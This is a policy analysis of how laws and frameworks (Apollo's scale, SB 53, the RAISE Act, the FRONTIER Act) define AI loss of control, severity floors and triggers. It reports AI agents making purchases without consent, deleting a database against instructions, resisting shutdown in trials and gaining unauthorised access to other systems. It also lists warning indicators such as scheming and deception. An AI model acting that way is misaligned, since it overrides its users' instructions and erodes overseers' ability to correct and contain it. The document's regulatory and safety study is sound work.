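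The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which gives a score of about 62 (the base-10 logarithm, 9.146, divided by 14.740 and multiplied by 100). The figure comes from a 2011 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies decided which events were serious enough to count as national events. They set the threshold for a cyberattack on data at $1 billion in economic losses, which the Apollo researchers adjusted for inflation. The threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million. If Apollo had used that lower figure, also adjusted for inflation, the line would have been at a score of about 55.

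### Testing the scale

The researchers used a single cost estimate per scenario for both axes, so all 12 points lie on the diagonal of the graph and the second axis adds no information. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures are not always equivalent, but they consider them close enough for these scenarios and cite evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more. That is a fair generalization, but a law has to deal with the exceptions. An AI-controlled chemical plant might explode and do $5 billion of damage in a second, after which there is nothing left to contain. A harmless program might copy itself to millions of computers and prove impossible to remove. Classified by cost, the explosion is bounded loss of control and the program is a deviation, even though only the program remains out of control.

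*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* treats permanence and severity as separate questions, noting that cases in which control is impossible to regain will vary in severity and need not end in extinction. People might survive indefinitely under systems they could never again direct. Apollo's scale has no category for this outcome, though it is surely the clearest example of losing control permanently. The study excludes human disempowerment as too uncertain, and where a scenario describes permanent disempowerment, the researchers count it as extinction.

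The lower boundary is also less secure than the study suggests. In a footnote, Stix and colleagues put the least costly scenario at $30 billion, which would score about 71, well above the floor of 62. But their appendix prices two scenarios below that. One is the theft of "billions of dollars", which they put at $3 billion, only about twice the floor. The other is the email tool, which comes to $6.32 billion because they assumed that the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder would rise by one percentage point, or 2.74 million people, at $2,305 each in medical costs. Had they assumed a rise of a fifth of a point, the cost would have been $1.26 billion and the scenario would have been a deviation. The claim that researchers never describe loss of control below the national threshold therefore rests partly on a guess about anxiety rates. The real gap in the data is higher up, with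 no scenarios between $6.32 billion and $2.26 trillion, a range that would include a $100 billion disaster.

Extinction scenarios make up a third of the sample, and Stix and colleagues warn that this share may be distorted. The harm from extinction is easy to estimate because everyone dies and everything loses its value, whereas the outcomes in the 28 discarded scenarios were too unclear to estimate. So we can't infer from the split between eight bounded and four strict scenarios which kind is likelier, or even which kind researchers write about most.

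For extinction and the lethal virus, the study values each life at $50,000. If the same value were applied to smaller events, the $1.4 billion floor would equal 28,000 deaths, so an AI system could kill 10,000 people and remain in the category for harm or inconvenience if it caused little property damage. The study doesn't apply the figure this way, but a drafter who copied the floor without adding a separate limit for deaths could end up with this result.

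Whether an event counts as bounded or strict loss of control may depend on how people respond. The scenario about automated production and one of the four extinction scenarios come from the same 2023 paper, which presents them as the best and worst outcomes of one story. In the best case, people shut the system down and suffer decades of hardship, while in the worst they die before they can organise a defence. In the early stages, an owner could not know which kind of loss of control it was facing, because that would depend partly on what the owner did next.

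Stix and colleagues don't treat any of the boundaries between their categories as exact, although a quick look at the graph may suggest otherwise. They call the upper boundary illustrative because they found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe, and they suggest that later work could measure health or wellbeing instead of money. They also describe loss of control as a "creeping problem", in which control may be gone well before any damage appears. This last caveat is the most awkward for their method, because they can't assign a monetary value to damage that hasn't appeared yet.

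There is still a basic difference between a system that misbehaves but stops when someone tells it to and one that causes national-scale damage while people struggle to contain it. A mandate should give these two problems different names.

### Does the EU Code cover everyday failures?

The distinction matters most for the Code of Practice, whose definition is the only one of these that supports legal duties today. It covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model, and models often act against instructions. Stix and colleagues give the example of Operator, an OpenAI agent whose user asked it only to find the cheapest option. Operator also made the purchase, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before buying anything. They also mention a coding agent that deleted a company's database against instructions. Read literally, the Code's definition could include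 both cases.

They reject that reading for two reasons. The first, and weaker, is that the literature contains no concrete scenario below the national threshold, so experts who speak of loss of control must mean something bigger. But the researchers chose works that discuss the implications of future AI progress, and people who write such works have little reason to describe an unwanted purchase. We would expect a sample like this to lack small events whatever the term means.

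Their second reason is that the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a "significant impact on the Union market", and one mistaken purchase does not. The Code requires its compulsory list of risks to be read in light of the AI Act's definitions, so this test applies to the listed risks too, though a critic could argue that they are exempt. On balance, Stix and colleagues are right that a single everyday failure is not what the Code means by loss of control.

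A provider may still have to account for such failures, because the impact requirement applies to the risk a model poses and not to each incident separately. Suppose an agent makes an unauthorised purchase once in every 10,000 tasks, and customers give it 50 million tasks a day. That is 5,000 unauthorised purchases a day, all from the same fault, which affects every business that built on the model. A regulator could reasonably ask whether the provider can still "reliably direct" the model. The Commission could settle much of the argument by stating that a single failure is evidence of the risk, which the provider must weigh, but is not itself loss of control.

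### A scale for warnings

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, starts from behaviour instead of damage. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" undesired outcomes. They borrow a method from intelligence agencies, which list in advance the signs that would precede an attack and watch for them. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations) and drift in a model's behaviour over time. Observers use what they see to set a warning level, which is either the baseline or one of five levels above it.

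| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators together; behaviour that becomes more frequent or sophisticated |
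| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Compromised control mechanisms, ineffective corrective measures and harm at scale, or a system that successfully pursues misaligned goals with cascading effects |

The Palisade shutdown trials show how the Institute's approach differs from Apollo's. The trials caused no economic loss, so Apollo's scale would place them at the very bottom. The Institute treats them as an indication of self-preserving behaviour, which is enough for level 1. Anyone monitoring for loss of control needs to notice such behaviour while it still does little harm.

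The criteria need tightening before any duty could depend on them. Several levels join their conditions with "and/or", so it is unclear whether measurable harm alone would put the world at level 4 or whether observers must also see concealment and widespread incidents. The indicators are also broad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code written by AI assistants as goal misgeneralisation, citing an analysis of more than 7,700 AI-generated files that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of them. If the same kind of insecure code appeared at many companies, it would seem to meet the level 3 criterion of a consistent pattern across deployments. Ministers would soon learn to ignore the scale if insecure code could trigger an alert marked "high".

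The paper takes no position on the current level, but it reports that its indicators have already appeared in deployed systems, which rules out levels 0 and 1 by its own criteria. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili described loss of control as a gradual erosion of human oversight that is already happening. The report calls it a hypothetical state. Both descriptions are defensible, since one is about a process and the other is about where that process ends. But if a mandate used the same term for both, whoever is responsible for carrying it out would be unsure whether their duty had begun.

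### Monitoring and emergency powers

The Institute's design is better for monitoring. It uses facts that observers can collect before anyone is hurt, takes small signs into account, and raises the level of concern in steps. A mistaken move from level 1 to level 2 does little harm. The body that runs it would also need a rule for lowering the level, because published findings accumulate and the level could otherwise rise just because more researchers were looking.

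Emergency powers need a threshold that rarely produces false alarms. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and their own definition doesn't provide one. Waiting for the Institute's level 5 would be too late, since by then corrective measures may have failed and harm may have spread. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that systems may already be in use at scale by level 4, and that AI works too fast for people to count on having time between detection and response. Apollo's strict category would be an even worse trigger, because nobody would be left to respond.

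Apollo's bounded category is the most promising basis for emergency powers, but it needs two changes. It should test severity and persistence separately and require both. It should also replace the final economic cost, which economists may need years to calculate, with a judgement that officials can make during the emergency. The powers might apply when a system is likely to cause national-scale damage unless someone stops it, and its operator has tried and failed to stop it or has no workable way to try. The exploding chemical plant would not qualify, because ordinary emergency services can handle it. The harmless program that nobody can remove would not qualify either, although a monitoring body should watch it.

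One law can contain both designs if it gives them different names, such as "control failure" for what the watcher records and "loss of control" for what justifies emergency action. The distinction matters for the bill before the U.S. Congress, which would ask the Department of Energy to develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". If Congress later granted such powers and reused the bill's definition, the government could have legal grounds to take over an AI company because a system had behaved "contrary to its instruction".

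## Deciding how much harm counts as catastrophic

A severity floor keeps small cases away from an owner that has the powers and staff for large ones. If emergency powers apply only to national-scale damage, officials need a way to tell a national disaster from a bad accident, and many drafters set a number. A law that sets the threshold at "more than 50 deaths" must also specify whether injuries count, whether deaths from several accidents are added together, and how directly the AI must have caused them. If the duty begins before anyone dies, the law must also specify how likely the deaths have to be.

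### California's floor

California has the best-known figures. Its governor signed SB 53, the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a large harm. A harm is large enough if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

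- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

A summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the harm figures and the events together, as if either alone made a risk catastrophic. The enacted text requires both, so a model that evades control poses a catastrophic risk only if the evasion could plausibly lead to harm above the threshold.

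On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count toward the same total, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would cross the threshold. Property damage has a separate threshold and is not combined with casualties. An accident that killed exactly 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would cross neither threshold, because each requires "more than" the stated figure.

The money figure covers only property. That property can be tangible or intangible, but a closing clause in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the full text, excludes any fall in the value of equity. A stock market crash therefore would not count, however large. Lost production might not count either. If a blackout shut factories for a week but broke no machines, most of the cost would be goods that were never made, and a company could argue that these were not property. A drafter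 who wants to cover blackouts should write "economic loss" instead.

The Act doesn't define "single incident". Suppose copies of one agent steal $2 million from each of 1,000 companies over six months. A prosecutor would call this one $2 billion campaign, and the developer's lawyer would call it 1,000 thefts. The single-incident limit is useful because without it any very popular product would eventually cross the threshold for catastrophic harm. A chatbot with a billion users might contribute to 60 deaths a year through bad medical advice, which is a serious problem but different from a disaster.

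"Materially contribute" is a fairly loose test of causation. A model that gives terrorists advice they use to make a weapon has contributed to the deaths, even though the terrorists do the killing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York's original bill was narrower and required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. California limits its test by excluding information that people can already find in substantially similar form, but a developer can't rely on this exclusion by showing that another foundation model provides the information.

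The Act sets no figure for how likely the harm must be. A model with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people would cause ten deaths on average, while a model almost certain to kill 40 would cause about 40. Yet only the first can be a catastrophic risk under the Act, and only if a one-in-1,000 chance is "material".

The list of events excludes more than the numerical thresholds do. If software built on a frontier model miscalculated drug doses and killed 500 hospital patients, the death toll would be ten times the minimum, but the risk of such an incident would still fall outside the definition. The software would not have made a weapon or evaded anyone's control. An unintentional error would not be murder, and manslaughter isn't on the list.

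### A second definition, and an office to receive reports

SB 53 separately defines a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report. There are four kinds:

- access to, changes to or removal of a model's weights without authorisation, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
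- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk (tests designed to elicit deception don't count)

One injury is enough for the first and third kinds, so the threshold for reporting is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk. That suits reporting, but the Act never defines "loss of control". The injury requirement partly makes up for this by excluding a coding assistant that ignores an instruction. It also excludes a model that escapes, copies itself to rented servers and hurts nobody, unless the model deceived its developer in the process.

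SB 53 requires the developer to report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The office must set up a way for developers and members of the public to submit reports, and must review those that developers send. From January 2027, it must also give the governor and the legislature an annual summary with the companies' names removed. Because the law defines which incidents count and makes the office responsible for reviewing developers' reports of them, a legislator who learned that those reports had gone unread for a year could identify the provision the office had violated.

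If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell "an authority" appropriate to the nature of the incident, but must work out which authority that is. One company might call the police and another a public health department, and the Office of Emergency Services might not hear about the incident until two weeks later.

The office can pass reports to other parts of government, but the Act gives it no power to stop a model. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

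SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. Under the whistleblower protection chapter, which AGORA's copy also reproduces, a theft of model weights qualifies even if it causes only property damage, while under the reporting chapter it qualifies only if someone is hurt. Two offices that read different chapters could therefore disagree about whether the same theft was an incident.

### New York's version

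New York's RAISE Act originally aimed to prevent "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the state amended the law before it took effect, replacing "critical harm" with California's term, "catastrophic risk", and adopting California's figures.

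The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same three events and the same four kinds of incident. Developers must report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so, which leaves less room for a company to delay by investigating. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

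The two states therefore set the same minimum level of harm but put very different offices in charge. An emergency office knows how to respond to disasters, while a financial regulator knows how to supervise companies. Neither choice is obviously wrong for an office that mostly reads reports, but the choice would matter much more if either state later gave its office the power to intervene.

### Federal law and the proposals of 2026

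US federal law defines "global catastrophic risk" in section 821 of title 6 of the US Code. The definition covers events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale, but it sets no numerical threshold. The 2022 act that introduced it requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of such risks, including those from emerging technologies.

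This floor is far higher than California's. An AI-assisted attack that killed 100,000 people in one American city would cause about 2,000 times as many deaths as California's figure, but might not set back civilisation worldwide. The definition's vagueness does little harm in a law that only requires officials to study a subject. But if a drafter reused it for an emergency power, whoever held that power would be unable to act until something close to the end of the modern world.

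The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, follows California instead. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The two then drew the narrower FRONTIER Act from the draft, and Obernolte introduced it on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

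The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but its definition of a critical safety incident drops the requirement that anyone be hurt. Loss of control of a frontier model is enough, and so is unauthorised access to its weights. The definition therefore covers the near misses that California leaves out. But the bill's list of definitions doesn't include "loss of control" either, and without the injury requirement, nothing else excludes routine cases of a model disobeying instructions. A cautious developer might report every unauthorised purchase by an agent.

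The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, "present" would let the Secretary immediately suspend a model with a material chance of causing a disaster in ten years, because the risk exists today even though the harm would come later. If Congress means that the harm itself must be close, it should apply "imminent" to the harm rather than the risk.

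Likelihood also matters under the bill because licensed outside verifiers would judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people, or 100 deaths on average, and its use in medicine should save 500 lives. If nothing else mattered, the model would pass. The minimum harm that counts as catastrophic therefore determines which dangers the verifiers weigh, but a model that could cause that much harm may still be acceptable.

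Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act after the Hugging Face breach, and was pushing for a committee session on the bill in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee early that month. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the AI bills that had cleared committees over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act has not become law, and if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

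In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of harm above either figure, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

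Safety advocates reacted angrily. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. He also argued that the draft would probably make court orders suspending models harder to get than they are under existing law, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risk. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a company known for promoting safety that was now on the defensive. But Hashim said the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

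Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the draft.

There is a reasonable case for involving a court, since an official who can halt a company's main product could use that power to punish the company for something else. The FRONTIER Act guards against this by letting the developer challenge an order after the Secretary issues it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, and a provisional order would expire after 45 days. This puts the burden of delay on the developer, whereas under Anthropic's version the dangerous model could stay in use while a court considered the government's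 case. A threshold of 50 deaths is easy to meet when a company only has to fill in a form, but very hard to meet when the government has to prove to a sceptical judge in advance that the deaths are imminent.

| Text | Floor | Lead body and main task | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Office of Emergency Services; reviews reports | In force |
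| RAISE Act (New York) | Same | Office in the Department of Financial Services; reviews reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Title 6, section 821 (US) | Significant harm to civilisation at the global scale | Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency; assess risks | In force |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Same as California | Commerce Department; reviews reports and can suspend models | Bill, not enacted |
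| Anthropic draft (US) | Same figures, with imminent risk, for blocking a model | Commerce Department; must ask a court to block a model | Draft; Anthropic has promised revisions |

### One failure in three countries

Suppose that one fault in a frontier model kills 30 people and does $400 million of property damage in each of three countries, and nobody else is seriously injured. If each country has adopted California's thresholds but counts only the harm at home, none would classify the harm as catastrophic. The combined harm is 90 deaths and $1.2 billion, which exceeds both thresholds.

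| Floor | One country's harm (30 deaths, $400 million) | All three (90 deaths, $1.2 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| One death, as for a serious incident under the EU AI Act | Crossed | Crossed |
| More than 50 people or $1 billion, as in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act | Not crossed | Crossed on both counts |
| More than 100 people or $1 billion, as in an earlier version of SB 53 | Not crossed | Crossed on money only |
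| Apollo Research's $1.4 billion, by property damage alone | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Harm to civilisation at the global scale | Not crossed | Not crossed |

The harm might count as a catastrophe under California law even if it did not in any of the three countries. SB 53's text does not limit the count to harm in California. The New York State Senate's text applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but it does not limit where the victims live. A court might hesitate to apply a state law to deaths abroad, and the fault would still have to fit one of the listed events. If the fault was a loss of control, the reporting duty in both states would begin with the first death.

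The gap grows as more countries count harm separately. If each of the EU's 27 member states used California's figures and counted harm separately, one incident could kill 1,350 people (27 × 50) and destroy $27 billion of property without exceeding the threshold in any of them.

An international owner therefore needs a mandate that counts harm wherever it occurs. It can't rely on countries to refer their catastrophes, because in this example no single country has one. National bodies would have to report much smaller harms, such as a single death linked to a frontier model, so that somebody could notice that three accidents had the same cause. The mandate should also count all harms from the same fault in the same model as one incident. Otherwise, a government that wanted to keep outsiders away could call its 30 deaths a separate event. The owner should keep a running total and start work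 when the total passes the floor, which might happen on the second day, long before there is a final count.

Financial losses are harder to add up fairly across countries than deaths. A bad storm can do $400 million of damage in a rich country, but the same loss is a tenth of a year's output for a country with a $4 billion economy. A single dollar threshold gives poor countries less protection because the things they lose cost less. One remedy is to add a second threshold, so that harm also counts as catastrophic if a country loses a stated share of its national output.

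### For and against a number

The main advantage of a numerical floor is that people can predict how it will apply. A developer can plan for it, an official who acts on it can defend the decision, and a court can count deaths more easily than it can decide what "significant" means. Because New York adopted California's figures, a developer can also use one risk assessment for both states, and a third legislature can copy the figures without debating them again. A floor also limits false alarms. Stix and colleagues fear that false alarms would teach people to regard loss of control as a remote and speculative threat.

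Critics object that requiring a minimum level of harm excludes early warnings, such as a model that escapes but does no harm. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by setting no minimum for reports of lost control and a high minimum for emergency orders. California only partly solved the problem, because it lowered the minimum for loss of control to one injury instead of removing it.

A numerical floor is also hard to apply before any harm has happened. No test can show that a model would kill 51 people rather than 49. A review by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, including severe-risk evaluations, depend on methods that do not yet exist. An assessor mostly needs to get only the order of magnitude of the harm right, since a pandemic would kill far more than 50 people and a faulty invoice would kill none.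 But the assessor must also judge how probable the harm is. When a developer and a regulator disagree about a model that has hurt nobody, they will usually be arguing over whether the risk is "material", and the figure of 50 can't help them settle that. Numerical floors are therefore much more useful for classifying past events than for judging risks.

The cut-offs are arbitrary as well. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 gives the floor as more than 100 people, and the Assembly's September 2025 analysis gives it as more than 50. The Act's findings give no reason for either figure. Defenders can reply that speed limits are arbitrary too, and that a road with a debatable limit is safer than one whose limit is "reasonable speed". The reply works as long as little depends on being just above or below the line. If crossing it could close down a company's main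 product, the company will dispute whether the fifty-first victim's injury was serious and whether two accidents were really one incident. A drafter can reduce these disputes by increasing the owner's powers in steps as the harm grows.

An arbitrary figure also needs regular review, but California's SB 53 does not require any for its $1 billion damage threshold. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers the law covers, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in ten years would buy what about $740 million buys today, so the threshold would fall by about a quarter in real terms without any decision by the legislature. New York's office can at least recommend changes to any part of that state's law in its annual report.

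The hardest objection concerns harms that cause neither deaths nor property damage. If people permanently lost the power to direct AI systems but nobody died and no property was damaged, the harm would be zero by California's figures. Apollo's scale has no category for this outcome either. Raising or lowering the figures would not fix this. A definition meant to cover such an outcome needs a separate condition, such as a lasting loss of the ability to direct or replace the systems that run essential public functions, and somebody will have to judge whether an event meets that condition without a figure to rely on.

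## Choosing the trigger and who declares it met

A severity floor helps officials classify a disaster after it happens, but an owner responsible for preventing one needs an earlier signal, called the trigger. Drafters can choose among five kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Who can observe it | How early it fires | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer and, in part, its cloud provider | Before or during training | A large model with no dangerous ability | A small or cheaply modified model that has one |
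| Tested capability | The developer and any testers it admits | Usually between training and release | A model that got a high score by cheating | An ability that the testers failed to bring out |
| Estimated probability of harm | Nobody directly; assessors calculate it | At any stage | An estimate built on pessimistic guesses | A route to harm that nobody imagined |
| Observed incident | The operator or the victim, if they notice | After something has gone wrong | An ordinary fault or a human attack | Slow change, or an intrusion that nobody detects |
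| Official declaration | Everyone, once an official makes it | Whenever the official decides | A declaration made under pressure to act | A declaration delayed under pressure to wait |

Compute, which the EU rules already use, gives the earliest warning. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using it only as an initial filter, because it is a poor guide to a model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide to harm. Such a crude trigger suits duties that impose little burden if the alarm is false, such as notifying a regulator or protecting a model's weights from theft.

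Capability tests come closer to the danger, but only people with access to the model can run them. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had left the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time. AISI did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, so a government tester's access seems to depend on the developer's consent. METR also tested Mythos 5.2, under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR's observations date from 23 September, but it published them on 9 November, so a regulator whose duty began with publication would have started nearly seven weeks after the observations were made.

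Companies use some models only internally. Casper and Mindermann suggest developing secure infrastructure that would let outside authorities track the internal use of systems that meet regulatory thresholds. They list this as a research priority, so a drafter can't assume the infrastructure exists.

An incident is stronger evidence than a test score, but it comes later, and it may be discovered long after it happens. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481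 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A law that counts its deadlines from when a company "becomes aware" of an incident would have allowed Anthropic about seven months of delay without fault, so it should also require companies to search for incidents.

Incident triggers also miss changes that have no clear beginning. An institution that gradually stops questioning its AI system, for example, may never have an incident to report. *Signals in the Noise* recommends that organisations monitoring AI look first for drift and entrenchment in authorised systems, as well as for escaped agents.

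### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A capability threshold specifies an ability that makes extra precautions necessary. The company frameworks written for the Seoul commitments mostly use capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise, by more than a stated number of percentage points, the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of damage.

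Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

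A drafter can't simply copy a number from one of these industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable likelihoods that range, depending on the industry and country, from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, a 100,000-fold difference.

The case for risk thresholds is that they directly address what people worry about. They let a government compare a cyberattack with a pandemic in the same units, and because they are set in advance, a company can't decide after seeing its results that the risk is acceptable. The objection is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. There is little accident data, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about possible attackers. A company that must stay under a limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate.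 One partial remedy is to have separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack, so that it is harder for any one of them to skew the total.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose a government will accept an added one-in-1,000 chance per year that a certain kind of attack succeeds, and its analysts expect 20 groups to attempt one each year. The model can then raise each group's chance of success by at most about one in 20,000. Testers work out which capability would give a group that much help, and that capability becomes the trigger. If the analysts are wrong and 200 groups try, the same capability carries about ten times the risk, and no test of the model would reveal the mistake.

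*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), written at the University of California, Berkeley, after the Seoul summit, defines intolerable risk very broadly. The definition includes severe harm to public safety and human rights, but also inequality and "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", which no inspector could measure. The paper's advice on thresholds is more useful to a drafter. It recommends making each threshold specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict, which is a good test for any trigger.

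They also want a margin of safety, so they argue that a threshold should apply when a model adds substantially to a risk, before the risk becomes severe. For a model whose weights anyone can download, they suggest setting the threshold at around half of human expert ability, because the company can't recall the model and users can remove its safeguards. Since safeguards can be removed, they argue that some thresholds should ignore them altogether. The Seoul commitments take safeguards into account, so the same model could pass under them and fail under a Berkeley threshold.

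A mandate needs a rule for uncertain results. Suppose testers estimate that a model raises novices' success rate by four percentage points, with a confidence interval from one to nine, and the limit is five. The model passes if the limit applies to the estimate itself and fails if it applies to the top of the interval. Raman and colleagues recommend further testing with a larger sample when the interval includes the limit. That is scientifically sound, but a mandate must also specify whether the company may release the model in the meantime.

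Practice since then has mostly followed the advice to rely on capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reached the same verdict, partly because the newer model still had several of the weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1.

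Most risk estimates are still given in words rather than numbers. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The supporting claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which an official couldn't compare with a limit of one in a million. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the reasoning from outside in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked from the report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Regulators can learn a good deal from such estimates, but they are too imprecise to determine when a legal duty starts or ends.

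### How many clean tests are enough

Ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of trials, so running a model repeatedly and counting failures may not settle whether the trigger has been met.

Let p be the chance that a model fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

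(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean trials, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the model fails less than once in 100 attempts. To show a rate below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean trials. If each trial is a full day's work for an agent, those trials take 82 years of running time, although a company can run many copies at once. To match the aviation limit of one in a billion, testers would need about three billion clean trials.

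The test also rejects many models that are good enough. A model with a true failure rate of one in 20,000 is twice as safe as the limit requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. With one failure in 30,000, the upper bound rises to about one in 6,300, and testers would need about 47,000 trials in total to bring it back under the limit. A drafter who writes "no failures in 30,000 trials" should expect developers of fairly safe models to fail often and ask for another attempt. If they can repeat the test until they pass, a pass no longer gives 95% confidence that the model meets the limit.

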